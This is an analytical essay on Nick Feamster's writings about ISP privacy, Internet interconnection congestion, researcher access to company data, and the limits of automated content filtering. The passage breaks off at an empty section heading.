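# Nick Feamster's Blog Posts and Substack Essays on Technology and AI

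## Who is Nick Feamster, and how does he use measurement to argue about policy?

Nick Feamster is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who studies the Internet by measuring it. He worked at Georgia Tech and then at Princeton, where he was for a time acting director of the Center for Information Technology Policy. He moved to Chicago in 2019 and is now Neubauer Professor of computer science, director of research at the Data Science Institute, and head of a laboratory on network operations and security. Feamster writes on his homepage that his results often bear on policy and that he works regularly with the City of Chicago and the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that regulates American communications networks. He has also researched spam, a subject he returned to when he wrote about filtering hate speech.

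From March 2015 to the autumn of 2018, Feamster wrote for Freedom to Tinker, CITP's blog on technology policy, which lists 21 posts under his name. The early posts are mostly about slow connections and what Internet companies know about their customers. Later ones cover insecure household devices, automated content moderation and a "data clearinghouse" for researchers. The 21 include posts by Noah Apthorpe, a colleague at Princeton, who wrote the 2018 posts on California's connected-device bill and on how owners of smart-home devices think about privacy, and who is the first of several authors on two more from that year.

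Internet measurement means collecting data on how networks and online services behave, such as how fast a connection runs, how long a message takes to arrive, and where traffic piles up. Internet service providers (ISPs), the companies such as Comcast that connect homes and businesses to the Internet, hold much of the data that would settle arguments about their own networks, but they seldom publish it. Feamster usually gets around this by measuring from users' homes and devices, which requires no data from the ISP. His BISmark project began putting specially programmed routers into homes in 2011 and at its peak covered about 400 homes in more than 30 countries. This kind of data served him well in an argument about privacy, but it was not enough for one about congestion, so he went to the ISPs for their own figures.

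### What an ISP can see

In early 2016, the FCC was considering privacy rules for ISPs. That February, Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech and senior counsel at the law firm Alston & Bird, published the working paper *Online Privacy and ISPs* with two colleagues, Hemmings and Kirkland. They argued that ISPs have a limited view of their customers, often narrower than other companies have. They gave three reasons. People spread their activity over many devices and connections, so one ISP carries only part of it. Encryption hides more and more of the traffic. And more people use virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a device's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company's server.

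Feamster wrote to the FCC's chairman about Swire's paper and posted much of the same text on the blog as *What Your ISP (Probably) Knows About You* (2016). He took no side on the rules, but he objected that Swire had left things out.

On the first reason, he granted that people who move around do not send all their traffic through one ISP, but the home connection still carries a lot of it. In the homes his group had studied, the median household had about five devices connected at any one time. Without inspecting the contents of packets, the researchers could tell what kinds of devices a household owned, how heavily people used each one, and sometimes when somebody was likely to be home. They could also list each home's most popular websites. The group needed human-subjects approval to collect this data, which Feamster offered as a sign of how sensitive it is. People can also stay on their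 ISP's network when they leave home. Comcast's Xfinity WiFi service, for example, had 10 million hotspots by mid-2015.

This shows that home traffic is revealing, but not what share of a person's online life one ISP sees, which was Swire and colleagues' point. Feamster noted that the Cisco statistics in their paper did not show that share either.

His argument about encryption was stronger. Before a device contacts a website, it normally sends the site's name to a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which returns a numerical address. In 2016 those lookups generally traveled unencrypted. Even when the connection to the site was encrypted, the opening exchange usually included the site's name in plain text, so the ISP could identify the site though it could not read the page. Lookups could also reveal which devices a household owned. A Nest thermostat regularly looked up an address at Nest, and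 a digital photo frame and a security camera looked up addresses at their makers, so the lookups alone identified them. Most of the devices his group had examined sent their traffic without any encryption.

Some of his points about VPNs are stronger than others. A computer usually gets its DNS server setting from its ISP, and many VPN programs left that setting alone. DNS lookups then came out at the far end of the tunnel and went straight back to the ISP's server. This leak is real but weaker than he made it sound, because the lookups arrive from the VPN company's address and the ISP will have trouble tying them to a customer. He also described an experiment with Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Philipp Winter, a postdoctoral researcher, found that requests leaving Tor for the 1,000 most popular websites crossed more than 350 ISPs, and that DNS lookups added another 173.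 Some ISPs therefore see the traffic, but the user's own ISP is not necessarily one of them. His best point was probably the simpler one that VPN software runs on computers and some phones but not on thermostats.

Swire answered the letter on the day Feamster sent it. Feamster had written that it was untrue to claim ISPs cannot learn about user activity from traffic, and Swire (2016) replied that the working paper made no such claim. The paper described limits on what ISPs can learn, notably that the encrypted share of backbone traffic had risen from 13% to 49% since April 2014, but it also said that host names, session lengths and traffic volumes stay visible under encryption. Swire called Feamster's facts "essentially complementary". In an update on March 9, Feamster conceded that inaccuracies were hard to prove without better data, and argued instead that the paper did not tell the whole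 story.

By then the two sides agreed on nearly everything an engineer could check, but still disagreed about how to describe it. Feamster has the stronger argument about encryption, because a percentage of encrypted traffic counts bytes, and a lookup of a few dozen bytes can reveal to an ISP which clinic's website a customer has opened. But he did not engage with the claim by Swire and colleagues that ISPs often see *less than others* do. In his closing paragraph, he asserts that an ISP sees more traffic from more devices than other parties, but the post contains no measurement of what Google or an advertising network sees.

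He also added a comment under the post to distinguish what ISPs could do from what they did. He wrote that the data came from routers his own project had installed, that he had no idea whether any ISP analyzed traffic this way, and that he thought it fair to assume ISPs mainly wanted to run their networks well. A reader disagreed, citing Comcast's practice of inserting ads into web pages. Home measurements could not settle this, because they can show what is in the data but not what a company does with it. That July, Swire took the working paper to the Senate Commerce Committee in testimony titled *How Will the FCC's Proposed Privacy Regulations Affect Consumers and Competition?* (2016).

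### Netflix, Comcast and the missing link

The congestion dispute had started earlier. Before 2014, Netflix had no direct connection to Comcast. It paid transit providers such as Cogent and Level 3, which carry traffic between other networks. They passed the video to Comcast at interconnection points, the physical links where two networks meet. Comcast and the transit providers exchanged traffic without charge, an arrangement called settlement-free peering.

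Around mid-2013 the BISmark routers began to record long delays every evening, when people watch video. When more traffic arrives at a link than it can carry, packets queue and everything behind them slows down, so Comcast customers had trouble reaching many destinations besides Netflix. Everyone involved knew that a direct high-capacity link between the two companies would fix the problem, but they disagreed about who should pay for it. Netflix said it already paid transit providers to reach Comcast's customers and that Comcast was letting the links fill up. Comcast said Netflix was flooding one transit route after another to force upgrades. In March 2014 Netflix paid for the direct link, and the delays went away.

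The comedian John Oliver and others presented this as Comcast deliberately slowing Netflix, and as a case for net neutrality, the principle that ISPs should not favor some traffic over other traffic. Feamster called that account false in *Why Your Netflix Traffic is Slow*, posted in March 2015. He saw no evidence that Comcast had singled out video. All traffic on the full links suffered, and Comcast won because most of its customers had no other broadband option. He thought competition among ISPs would help more than rules on prioritizing traffic. A reader objected privately that making Netflix pay for an upgrade could well count as paid priority. Feamster called this a great point and blamed the confusion on unclear terms, but still insisted that charging for a link is different from throttling traffic.

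A week later, in *Where is Internet Congestion Occurring?* (2015), Feamster suspected that some of the congestion was inside the transit networks, as well as at their interconnection points with Comcast. Most people thought the question was settled and that the interconnection points were the bottleneck.

A speed test run from a home measures the whole path to a distant server and gives one number for all the links along it, so it is hard to tell which link is slow. Measurement Lab's *ISP Interconnection and its Impact on Consumer Internet Performance* (2014) addressed this by comparing paths. Measurement Lab, a consortium that runs public test servers, placed some of them inside transit networks. If tests from Comcast homes to a server in Cogent were slow while tests from Cablevision homes to the same network were fast, the consortium concluded that the trouble lay where Comcast and Cogent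 met. Feamster objected that the two paths may also use different links inside Cogent. The comparison rules out only the links that both paths share, so the trouble could be inside Cogent instead.

An engineer at Cogent had admitted that in February and March 2014 the company prioritized its retail customers' traffic during congestion and treated Measurement Lab's tests as retail traffic. The tests therefore got priority over much of the traffic they were supposed to represent, and part of the recovery in speeds that spring may have been an artifact of this.

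CAIDA, an Internet research group in San Diego, developed another method, which sends small probes to the near and far sides of a link and compares the delays. This is more direct, but it requires knowing which link joins the two networks, and router addresses don't reliably identify it. The reply to a probe may also return by a different route and be delayed there.

Feamster's own evidence for the transit theory was thin too. He and Swati Roy had found in 2013 that more than 60% of the correlated slowdowns they observed arose close to the Measurement Lab servers and not in the ISPs' networks, but they had not recorded the routes and could not name the links. He also argued that Comcast, Verizon and Time Warner Cable were unlikely to have had full interconnections at the same hours for nearly a year by coincidence. But the congestion could have had a common cause. If Netflix was reaching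 all three ISPs through the same few transit companies, the same evening audience would fill all three sets of links at once.

Steve Schultze, in a long comment, doubted that the location of the congestion mattered. He argued that if Comcast's interconnections were full, its customers were already suffering from its choices, and that competition among transit providers would resolve congestion inside Cogent. Feamster answered that congested transit networks would also have pushed Netflix toward a direct deal and weakened its bargaining position, so a regulator would need to know about congestion in both places. In *Monitoring Interconnection Performance Since the Open Internet Order*, Measurement Lab again pointed to slowdowns that recurred daily for months as a sign of too little capacity.

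### The Interconnection Measurement Project

The ISPs could see their side of these links directly, and in 2016 Feamster persuaded seven of them to share some of that data: Bright House Networks, Comcast, Cox, Mediacom, Midco, Suddenlink and Time Warner Cable. Together they served about half of American broadband subscribers. Feamster (2016) reported on their data from October 2015 through February 2016 in *Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points*.

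Each ISP ran the same monitoring system, from DeepField Networks. Each row of data covered five minutes and listed the ISP, the region, an anonymized partner network, the bytes in and out, and the capacity. The system sampled packets, typically one in 1,000. Feamster compared traffic estimates from a coarser sample, one in 8,000, with the routers' own byte counts on 250 links over a day, and the two agreed to within about 2% on average.

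The main result was that the ISPs' interconnections, taken together, were about 50% full at peak times. In *An Unprecedented Look into Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points*, the blog post that announced the paper, he added that no single ISP went above 66%. Capacity was growing by about 3% a month.

The ISPs that supplied the data were a party to the dispute it bore on. According to the paper's acknowledgments, support from CableLabs, the cable industry's research consortium, made the work possible. All seven ISPs were cable companies. Neither the announcement nor *The Interconnection Measurement Project*, the post that launched the project's website, mentions CableLabs' support. That support does not make the figures wrong, but readers of the blog would have wanted to know about it, because "plenty of spare capacity" was a welcome finding for companies accused of letting their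 links fill up.

The more serious problem is the averaging. Aggregate utilization is total traffic divided by total capacity. If one of ten equal-sized links is full and the other nine are at 44%, the aggregate is just under 50%, even though everyone whose traffic depends on the full link gets poor service. Feamster acknowledged that the public data could not rule out heavy use of individual links. Confidentiality agreements between the ISPs and their partners prevented him from showing data for single links.

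He had two answers. First, routers spread traffic evenly over the parallel links in a group, so the group's average should describe each link fairly well. Second, he published a chart of peak use across all the links, without names. On that chart, links with about 10% of total capacity had a 95th-percentile utilization above 95%, meaning they were more than 95% full for at least a twentieth of the month, or about 35 hours. Spread over a month's evenings, that is more than an hour a night, which is roughly the congestion a Netflix subscriber would have complained about in 2013.

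The published figures therefore showed that some links were full, but not whose links they were. claffy, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Policy challenges in mapping Internet interdomain congestion*, considered this a fatal flaw. They had recently served as the independent experts who designed interconnection reporting for AT&T under an FCC merger condition, and they had a measurement project of their own. They argued that an ISP's total spare capacity across all its partners means little, because Netflix cannot send its video over Google's links, and that the totals concealed "exactly the information a regulator needs to see". They also doubted that traffic spreads evenly where a company has several groups of links in one city. In their view, the project behind the figures had revealed nothing that could settle any of the disputes about interconnection.

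That last judgment is too harsh, since a general shortage of capacity was plausible in 2015 and the data is evidence against it. But they were right on the Netflix question. Feamster went further than his data in the 2016 paper, writing that most senders could route their traffic over links with spare capacity and that congestion seen from homes might reflect "the inefficient use of existing capacity". This is close to Comcast's argument. He dropped both statements from the follow-up, *A Longitudinal Study of Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (Feamster, 2017), which covered 18 months and again found about 50% use at peak. He concludes there only that certain interconnection points have spare capacity, while specific links may be heavily used. The abstract still calls the routes "substitutable", though, which claffy and colleagues had disputed.

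Later probing from outside the ISPs had similar results. Between March 2016 and December 2017, it showed no widespread, lasting congestion on the direct links of eight large American ISPs, though some links were congested in recurring patterns.

CableLabs now publishes *The Interconnection Measurement Project*, which covers Comcast, Charter, Cox and Mediacom from January 2018 to December 2024. Peak use has stayed between 28% and 35% since mid-2021, and the highest figure was 41%, in the first pandemic spring. Outside one stretch in 2020 and 2021, only about 0.1% of incoming traffic crossed links that were more than 95% full. This statistic is better than the old average because it weights the full links by the traffic they carry, but it still does not name them. It also cannot count traffic that was never sent because a link was full, since senders slow down when packets go missing and a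 video service may switch to a lower-quality picture.

### From two disputes to a general claim

The FCC adopted privacy rules for ISPs in the autumn of 2016, and Congress revoked them the following spring. Feamster responded with *Innovation in Network Measurement Can and Should Affect the Future of Internet Privacy* (2017), in which he extended his case-by-case work into an argument about how to write such rules. He wrote that technologists should first establish who can collect which data, then work out what someone could infer from it and build monitoring tools that need less of it.

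Feamster's main argument is that a rule listing forbidden kinds of data will tend to leave private facts exposed, because the same fact can be inferred from many kinds. His example is whether someone is at home. An ISP could tell from a drop in traffic, even if the customer encrypted everything and used a VPN. Google could tell from cookies that the same person was browsing at the office. Some of the most revealing data is also the most useful. DNS records show which sites people visit, and network operators use them to find infected computers. He wanted lawmakers to decide which facts deserve protection and work backward from there.

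Feamster also returned in the post to the part of Swire's case he had passed over, though he didn't say so. He wrote that if a browsing history has leaked, "your ISP is a less likely culprit" than a company like Google. Deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of packets, was expensive, and ISPs would say they used it on only a small fraction of their links. In 2016 he had stressed that a cheap Netgear router could capture all of a home's traffic. The two statements are compatible, since the 2016 one is about what is possible on a home line and the later one is about what is common across a large network. But his emphasis had shifted considerably toward Swire's position, and his evidence for what was common came from the ISPs themselves.

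His example of a better tool was Sonata, a system that his doctoral student Arpit Gupta was leading. To find the average packet loss on Netflix streams in Seattle with the tools of 2017, an operator had to record all the traffic and all the DNS lookups and search through them afterward. With Sonata, the operator writes the question first. The system then works out the smallest set of data that will answer it and collects only that, so the ISP stores less data that could be leaked or subpoenaed.

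Feamster's approach would be harder for a regulator to enforce than the one he criticized. An inspector can check whether a company records DNS lookups, but would have to watch the company's analysts to know what they infer from the lookups. Sonata helps only partly, because it limits collection to what is needed to answer a question the operator chooses, and an ISP could ask for its customers' browsing histories.

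## How should researchers get data from companies that may dislike the results?

Feamster proposed a data clearinghouse, an independent body that would judge researchers' requests for company data and select studies by their benefits and risks, in *Is It Time for an Data Sharing Clearinghouse for Internet Researchers?* He posted it on April 10, 2018, the day Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about Facebook's handling of its users' data. Facebook was being criticized because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained some of that data through an academic. Feamster pointed out that Facebook was facing questions about researchers' use of its data while promising data to other researchers. The day before the hearing, it had announced a program to give data to scholars studying its effect on elections.

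### Working for a company or with one

Researchers depend on companies for data they cannot collect themselves. Feamster quotes an Internet operator he knows on how to get it: "Show Internet operators you can do something useful, and they'll give you data." In practice, researchers get this data by either taking a job at the company or collaborating with it from outside.

Researchers can get a company's data by working there, as Feamster has at AT&T, an ISP; Verisign, a DNS company; and Damballa, an Internet security firm. Employees see data that nobody else has, which helps them write impressive papers. In the 2000s, the research labs at AT&T and Sprint published many papers on the Internet's backbone, and by 2018 Google and Facebook were doing the same for data centers. Outsiders cannot reproduce this work because they cannot get the data. Employees also have limited freedom to choose their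 questions or publish results that hurt the company. Feamster adds that a whole field can focus too heavily on areas where data is abundant and neglect others.

An outside collaborator usually starts by testing an idea on whatever data is available, then takes the results to a company, which may supply more data. Feamster says he has often worked this way, and it goes well when both sides have the same goal, such as filtering spam or detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers). In *The Effects of the Forthcoming FCC Privacy Rules on Internet Security* (2016), he described using registration records to identify cybercriminals before they launched attacks, which required access to every .com registration. He had also studied how Internet speed relates to usage, with ISP data on how many bytes individual customers used.

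When research bears on policy, a company that expects to dislike the results can refuse to share data or ask to review the results before publication. Even technically sound work invites suspicions of "capture", meaning that the researcher has traded a convenient finding for access. Feamster's own interconnection project was open to this suspicion because it had the cable industry's support.

Feamster warns that some results may never come to light this way. The damage probably goes further. The interconnection project shows that companies sometimes share data during a policy fight, but if they share mainly when they expect to like the answer, the published studies as a group will favor the companies even if each study is sound. Somebody other than the company has to choose at least some of the questions, because better methods in any one study won't correct this bias.

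### Five criteria and an open question

Feamster already had a draft of the rules such a body might apply. While the FCC was writing its privacy rules for ISPs in 2016, he worried that limits aimed at advertisers would also cut off network researchers. That August he and several colleagues proposed wording for an exemption. In the 2018 post he gives its criteria as follows:

1. The research aims to promote the security, stability and reliability of networks, with clear benefits for Internet innovation, operations or security.
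2. Its goals do not include compromising consumers' privacy.
3. Its benefits offset the privacy risks of sharing the data.
4. The researchers reduce those risks, using de-identified data wherever possible.
5. The data adds value to the research.

The FCC's rule, as printed in the Federal Register (2016), allows ISPs to share customer data without asking the customer when the purpose is research to improve or protect networks, and it cites Feamster on why such research needs the data. But the FCC expressly declined to adopt the exemption he and his colleagues had drafted, along with its criteria. It said only that similar steps could be "useful factors" in judging whether an ISP had shared data reasonably. So CITP was only roughly right when it announced, on the rule's release, that researchers had received an exemption.

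The rule also allowed ISPs to share data for this purpose but did not require them to. Congress repealed the rule in *Public Law 115-22* (2017), before it had taken effect. In *Dissecting the (Likely) Forthcoming Repeal of the FCC's Privacy Rulemaking* (2017), Feamster wrote that the repeal preserved the status quo because ISPs had always been legally able to share customer data. Researchers therefore still depended on an ISP's willingness to share data.

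Some readers of the 2016 post thought researchers already had too much freedom. One did not want researchers to see the contents of his traffic without his explicit consent, and he distrusted hashing, which replaces an address with a scrambled code. Older Internet addresses consist of four numbers from 0 to 255. If researchers hash each number separately, anyone can compute all 256 possible codes and look up the originals. And if the same address always produces the same code, the researcher can link one person's sessions over time.

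Feamster granted that hashing is imperfect, but said researchers sometimes need it to tell users apart. He answered that most network research does not need personal information, and that university review boards, which approve studies involving people, weigh the risks so that researchers do not judge themselves. He was right that the research had been useful. By his account, the botnet work led to commercial products covering hundreds of millions of homes. But he told the reader to start by assuming that researchers generally follow ethical standards, which the reader doubted.

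Another reader worried that the exemption would create a favored class of professional researchers. Feamster replied that the exemption depended on the nature of the research, not on membership in any group. Yet he wrote in his post that the goal was to create an exception for "researchers at universities and research labs", and the FCC noted that the proposal singled out categories of researchers as less risky.

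In 2018 Feamster said that who applies the criteria was a harder question, which he and his colleagues had not addressed. University review boards can assess a data-sharing agreement, but Cambridge Analytica had shown that a project can look like research without being it, and a company may have no reason to examine the agreement on its merits. He thought every such agreement might come to need independent review, and asked who the third party would be if no university is involved.

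### Trying the criteria on a moderation study

Feamster did not work through an example, but a hypothetical one shows how much the criteria leave out. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a platform removes lawful posts, and asks it for a random sample of removed posts with the reason for each removal.

The study fails the first criterion, since it concerns speech, not the security, stability or reliability of networks. It passes the second, because it does not aim to expose anyone's private life. The third requires judgment, because some posts will contain things their authors would rather nobody read again, and a reviewer would have to weigh that against the value of finding wrongful removals. The fourth is difficult, because the researcher can drop names and account numbers but needs the text to judge whether a post was lawful, and the text may identify its author. The study does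 best on the fifth, because an outsider can save public posts and see which ones disappear but usually cannot tell whether the platform or the author removed them.

So the criteria would exclude a moderation study that can hardly be done without the company's data, even though Feamster lists evaluations of platforms' content moderation among the work that companies have little incentive to help. The criteria fit such studies poorly because they came from a rule about ISPs and network security. This is easy to fix, because the moderation study would pass a broader test he offers elsewhere in the post, whether a problem matters "for the health of the Internet, or for the benefit of consumers".

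Even after the repair, the five criteria only help decide whether sharing would be acceptable. They can stop a company from giving data to the next Cambridge Analytica, but they can't make a reluctant company share data. Feamster writes that an independent third party would evaluate and select the studies, but he doesn't say what would happen if the company then refused.

### Measuring without the companies

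A reader of the clearinghouse post suggested that researchers instead run their own facilities for gathering data, independently of the companies, as Feamster did with BISmark. Nobody can then withhold the data or ask to see the paper first, and other researchers can check the results.

David Clark of MIT, one of the designers of the Internet's protocols, and kc claffy of CAIDA have spent much of their careers on such measurement, and they think it is not enough. In *Challenges in measuring the Internet for the public Interest* (2021), they argue that measurements from the edge often let researchers only infer how a network behaves. Researchers can probe only a small fraction of networks, and most traffic starts elsewhere. Large services increasingly deliver their content from servers inside other companies' networks, where researchers often cannot attach probes. If researchers record passing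 traffic instead, they run into the privacy problem again, and modern links carry so much traffic that storing it is prohibitively expensive.

Funding is another obstacle, because research grants typically last three years, while a useful record of the Internet has to continue for decades. In the journal version of the paper, claffy and Clark (2022) mention a public archive of domain-name records that is now at CAIDA because the student who started it could not keep it going.

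They therefore want independent measurement and better access to company data, and some of their proposals resemble Feamster's. They suggest an oversight committee, "a kind of meta-IRB" (an IRB is a university review board), that would develop good practice for anonymizing data and match researchers with companies. They also recommend standard terms under which researchers promise not to re-identify anyone or repost the data, but may publish whatever analysis others need to review the work. They have less confidence in existing IRBs than Feamster had in 2016, and call the boards' decisions "surprisingly variable across institutions". IRBs also expect a well-defined question before they approve a study, which rules out exploring data without one.

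Clark and claffy also explain why companies refuse to share data, which Feamster treats more briefly. Some data, such as Facebook's network of friendships, reflects how one business works and may reveal its secrets. Every company has records of break-ins and losses, and might gain from pooling them. Speed tests and lists of malicious sites are commercial products, but old copies have little market value and are still useful for research. A clearinghouse would probably do well with the last two kinds of data and struggle with the first, which includes a platform's record of what it has removed. For data of that first kind, Clark and claffy look to government to limit companies' liability and to treat data sharing as a normal duty of critical infrastructure.

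### Facebook's experiment

Feamster called Facebook's election program, which was close to what he had in mind, "an exciting step" and wanted to see whether it could serve as a model. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford had designed it around a commission of scholars that would act as a trusted third party between the company and researchers. They named the organization Social Science One.

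Schrage and Ginsberg (2018), two Facebook executives, set out the terms in *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media's Impact*. The commission would set the research agenda and choose the projects, the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) would run the peer review, and foundations would pay. Facebook gave up any right to review or approve findings before publication. These terms addressed most of the drawbacks Feamster had listed, but the company kept some control. Its own privacy and research teams would review each request for its data, and the data would stay on its servers. The program was also to be "entirely forward looking", so it excluded the 2016 presidential election, even though that was the election people were arguing about.

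Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ* said the commission had a right and a duty to report publicly if Facebook withheld relevant data. The main dataset, which was to cover the web links that people shared on Facebook, was still incomplete in August 2019, more than a year after the launch. In a letter quoted by Nelson (2019), the SSRC's president, the funders wrote that the 83 scholars with approved proposals had only part of the data they had been told to expect, and that some could not do their studies at all. The funders gave Facebook until September 30. That December, in a statement from Social Science One, the program's European advisers and its two co-chairs called the situation "untenable" and the reduced dataset that scholars had received "extremely limited in scientific value".

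The Hewlett Foundation and the other funders declined to extend their support, and the original grant program wound down at the end of 2019. The Omidyar Network, one of the funders, said it had never released its money because Social Science One had not met its obligations.

Facebook delivered the full dataset early in 2020. It covered 38 million links, each shared publicly more than 100 times, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. The company later extended it through October 2022. The dataset was valuable, but it came too late for many of the scholars the program had selected.

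None of this shows that Facebook was afraid of the results. The funders blamed technical and legal difficulties that nobody had fully understood at the start, and privacy law was a real obstacle. But the advisers could not tell how big an obstacle it was, so they asked the platforms to publish formal analyses of the legal barriers they claimed to face. The commission could choose studies and complain in public, but it could not force Facebook to deliver the data or test the company's reasons for the delay.

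The advisers also asked for independent auditors to check the platforms' data. In September 2021, Facebook announced that its American figures had left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had just published *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* using those figures, and they reran their analysis in an addendum. Fake news made up 10% of clicks for December 2018 in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes it less likely that the company slanted the numbers on purpose.

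Their original finding also held up. A representative sample from the audience-measurement company Nielsen put the true figure at about 2.5%. The dataset overstated it because it excluded links with fewer public shares, which were less likely to be fake news. The correction changed little in this case, but the dataset was missing half of a country's users, and outside scholars were already using it in published work. A clearinghouse that vets researchers and their proposals would not catch this kind of error unless it could also inspect the company's data.

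Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran a separate study of the 2020 election with outside academics. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta stressed that the academics were unpaid and fully independent. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who observed the project throughout, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. But he concluded that it was not a model for the future because the researchers had "independence by permission", as he discussed in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

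For a time, Meta also had something like a clearinghouse for its Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. In a letter posted on Senator Chris Coons's website, Meta wrote that ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, processed and reviewed all applications. Researchers now apply through Meta's own tool, according to ICPSR's SOMAR application guide, but ICPSR still offers a secure place to analyze the data.

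### A regulator decides

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, compels the largest platforms to give data to vetted researchers. Clark and claffy quoted the European Commission's 2020 proposal for the Act and contrasted it with American inaction. Under Article 40, the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, vets the researchers. For Facebook and YouTube, that country is Ireland.

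Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Once the regulator sends a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator also decides whether to grant those changes, and a platform that breaks the law risks a fine. The procedure opened on October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

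This fills the main gap in Feamster's proposal, because platforms must now provide the data once a request is approved. The study of lawful posts would also have a better chance of approval than under his 2016 criteria, because research under Article 40 must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, and the Act counts harm to freedom of expression among them. A platform would probably object that a sample of removals and the reasons for them reveals how its moderation system works. The regulator would then have to decide whether that is a trade secret worth protecting.

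A legal order would not have solved all of Facebook's problems in 2019, because a regulator can order a company to hand over data before anyone has worked out how to anonymize it. Article 40 of the Act also applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it does not cover ISPs. A researcher who wants to know which of Comcast's links are full still has to ask Comcast or try to infer it from outside its network.

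## Can software decide which posts should come down?

Feamster was worried about platforms removing lawful posts before he proposed the clearinghouse. He posted *SESTA May Encourage the Adoption of Broken Automated Filtering Technologies* on September 18, 2017, the day before a Senate hearing on the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA). In March 2018, the day after a workshop in Berlin, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Online Content Moderation*. Both posts argued that software was much worse at recognizing unlawful speech than lawmakers believed. He had spent more than ten years building classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples how to categorize new items) to catch spam and other unwanted traffic.

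### Section 230 and SESTA

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, courts may not treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Someone defamed by a Facebook user can sue the user, but generally not Facebook. The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property. The provision, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, also protects platforms that take posts down in good faith, even if the posts are lawful.

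Courts had applied Section 230 to Backpage.com, a website that plaintiffs accused of knowingly helping sex traffickers. SESTA's sponsors wanted to remove that defense. On the day Feamster published his second post, the Senate passed their bill 97 to 2 as part of a House bill, as Eggerton (2018) reported in *Hill Passes Bill Targeting Online Sex Trafficking*. The House bill became law that April.

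Feamster expected platforms to filter too heavily for fear of liability. The Senate Commerce Committee's report *Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act of 2017* (2018) offers some reassurance, since the bill applied to sites that knowingly assisted trafficking and platforms kept their protection for good-faith removals. Platforms still have a reason to remove too much, because they have little to fear from the law when they do, but may have to argue in court about what they knew if they leave a post up. Lawsuits may also have become harder to avoid since August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from lawsuits. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objected that the law was valuable mainly because it ended baseless cases early.

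### Recognizing a copy and judging a meaning

Feamster quoted a letter to Congress claiming that any start-up could cheaply get "artificial intelligence and filtering software". He thought such claims confused checking whether an upload is a copy of something on a list with trying to work out what a post means when nobody has seen it before. Companies had working products for finding copies, and people took these as proof that software could also judge meaning.

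The simplest way to find copies is to hash each whole file and compare the hash with those of known files. This is fast and almost never confuses two different files. But if someone trims a fraction of a second from a song, the hash changes completely and the program misses the copy.

Fingerprinting programs are harder to fool because they examine the sound or picture itself. In *The Limits of Filtering*, Engstrom and Feamster look closely at Echoprint, which identifies songs. It splits the sound into eight frequency bands, records when beats start in each band, and turns the gaps between them into codes. It then looks up the codes in an index of known recordings and reports a match only if one recording scores well above the rest. This works even if someone saves the song in another format, but changing the song's speed can defeat it.

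A correct match still doesn't show that an upload is unlawful, because the program can identify a song but not why somebody used it. The same thirty seconds may infringe copyright in one video and be fair use in another, where a critic is discussing the song.

Evan Engstrom worked for Engine, a nonprofit that, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Filters Are Expensive and Far From Perfect* (2017), represents start-ups and the tech community. Engine had an interest in the conclusion because start-ups would have had to pay for mandatory filters. But the technical points are easy to check because Echoprint's code is public.

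Feamster's use of Echoprint's error rate is less careful. Echoprint's designers reported errors of 1–2% in a test with 30 million recordings. Feamster wrote in the SESTA post that email providers would not accept a spam filter that wrongly blocked more than 0.01% of legitimate messages, and that fingerprinting services might therefore be "many orders of magnitude" too inaccurate. But 1% is a hundred times 0.01%, or two orders of magnitude. His report with Engstrom, six months earlier, put the limit for spam filters at about 0.1%, and Echoprint's error rate is only ten to twenty times that. Echoprint's 1–2% also includes songs it failed to recognize, while the spam limit counts only legitimate messages that the filter blocks. Echoprint may still have been too inaccurate to remove uploads by itself, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

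### Why spam is a poor guide

Spam filters once relied on the text of messages too. Spammers responded with tens of thousands of ways to spell "Viagra", padded their messages with Shakespeare, and moved the advertisement into images and spreadsheets. About ten years before the SESTA post, Feamster and his colleagues turned to signals from how spammers send mail, such as the volume of messages and where they come from. Changing how they send millions of messages is harder for spammers than rewording one. Many spam filters came to use such signals.

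So the success people cited came partly from no longer trying to read the message. This approach doesn't help much with hate speech, where one person with an ordinary account can write a single unlawful post.

Unlawful posts are also rare, unlike spam. Feamster did not work out how this affects a filter, but it strengthens his case. A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are unlawful. Its classifier catches 99% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 990 unlawful posts and 9,990 lawful ones. If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, it takes down about ten lawful posts for every unlawful one.

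If a classifier with the same error rates sorted a million emails, half of them spam, it would flag 495,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. For about 90% of the platform classifier's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of lawful posts, the limit Feamster gave for spam filters in the SESTA post.

Hate speech is also harder to define than spam. Parody and irony can use the same words as sincere hate speech. Words change their meaning, and people sometimes adopt a slur that was used against them, so a filter that looks for the slur will flag the group it was supposed to protect. The law differs by country. Feamster's examples were Germany, where Nazi propaganda is illegal, and Spain, where it is illegal to insult the king.

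### Complaints and a secret list

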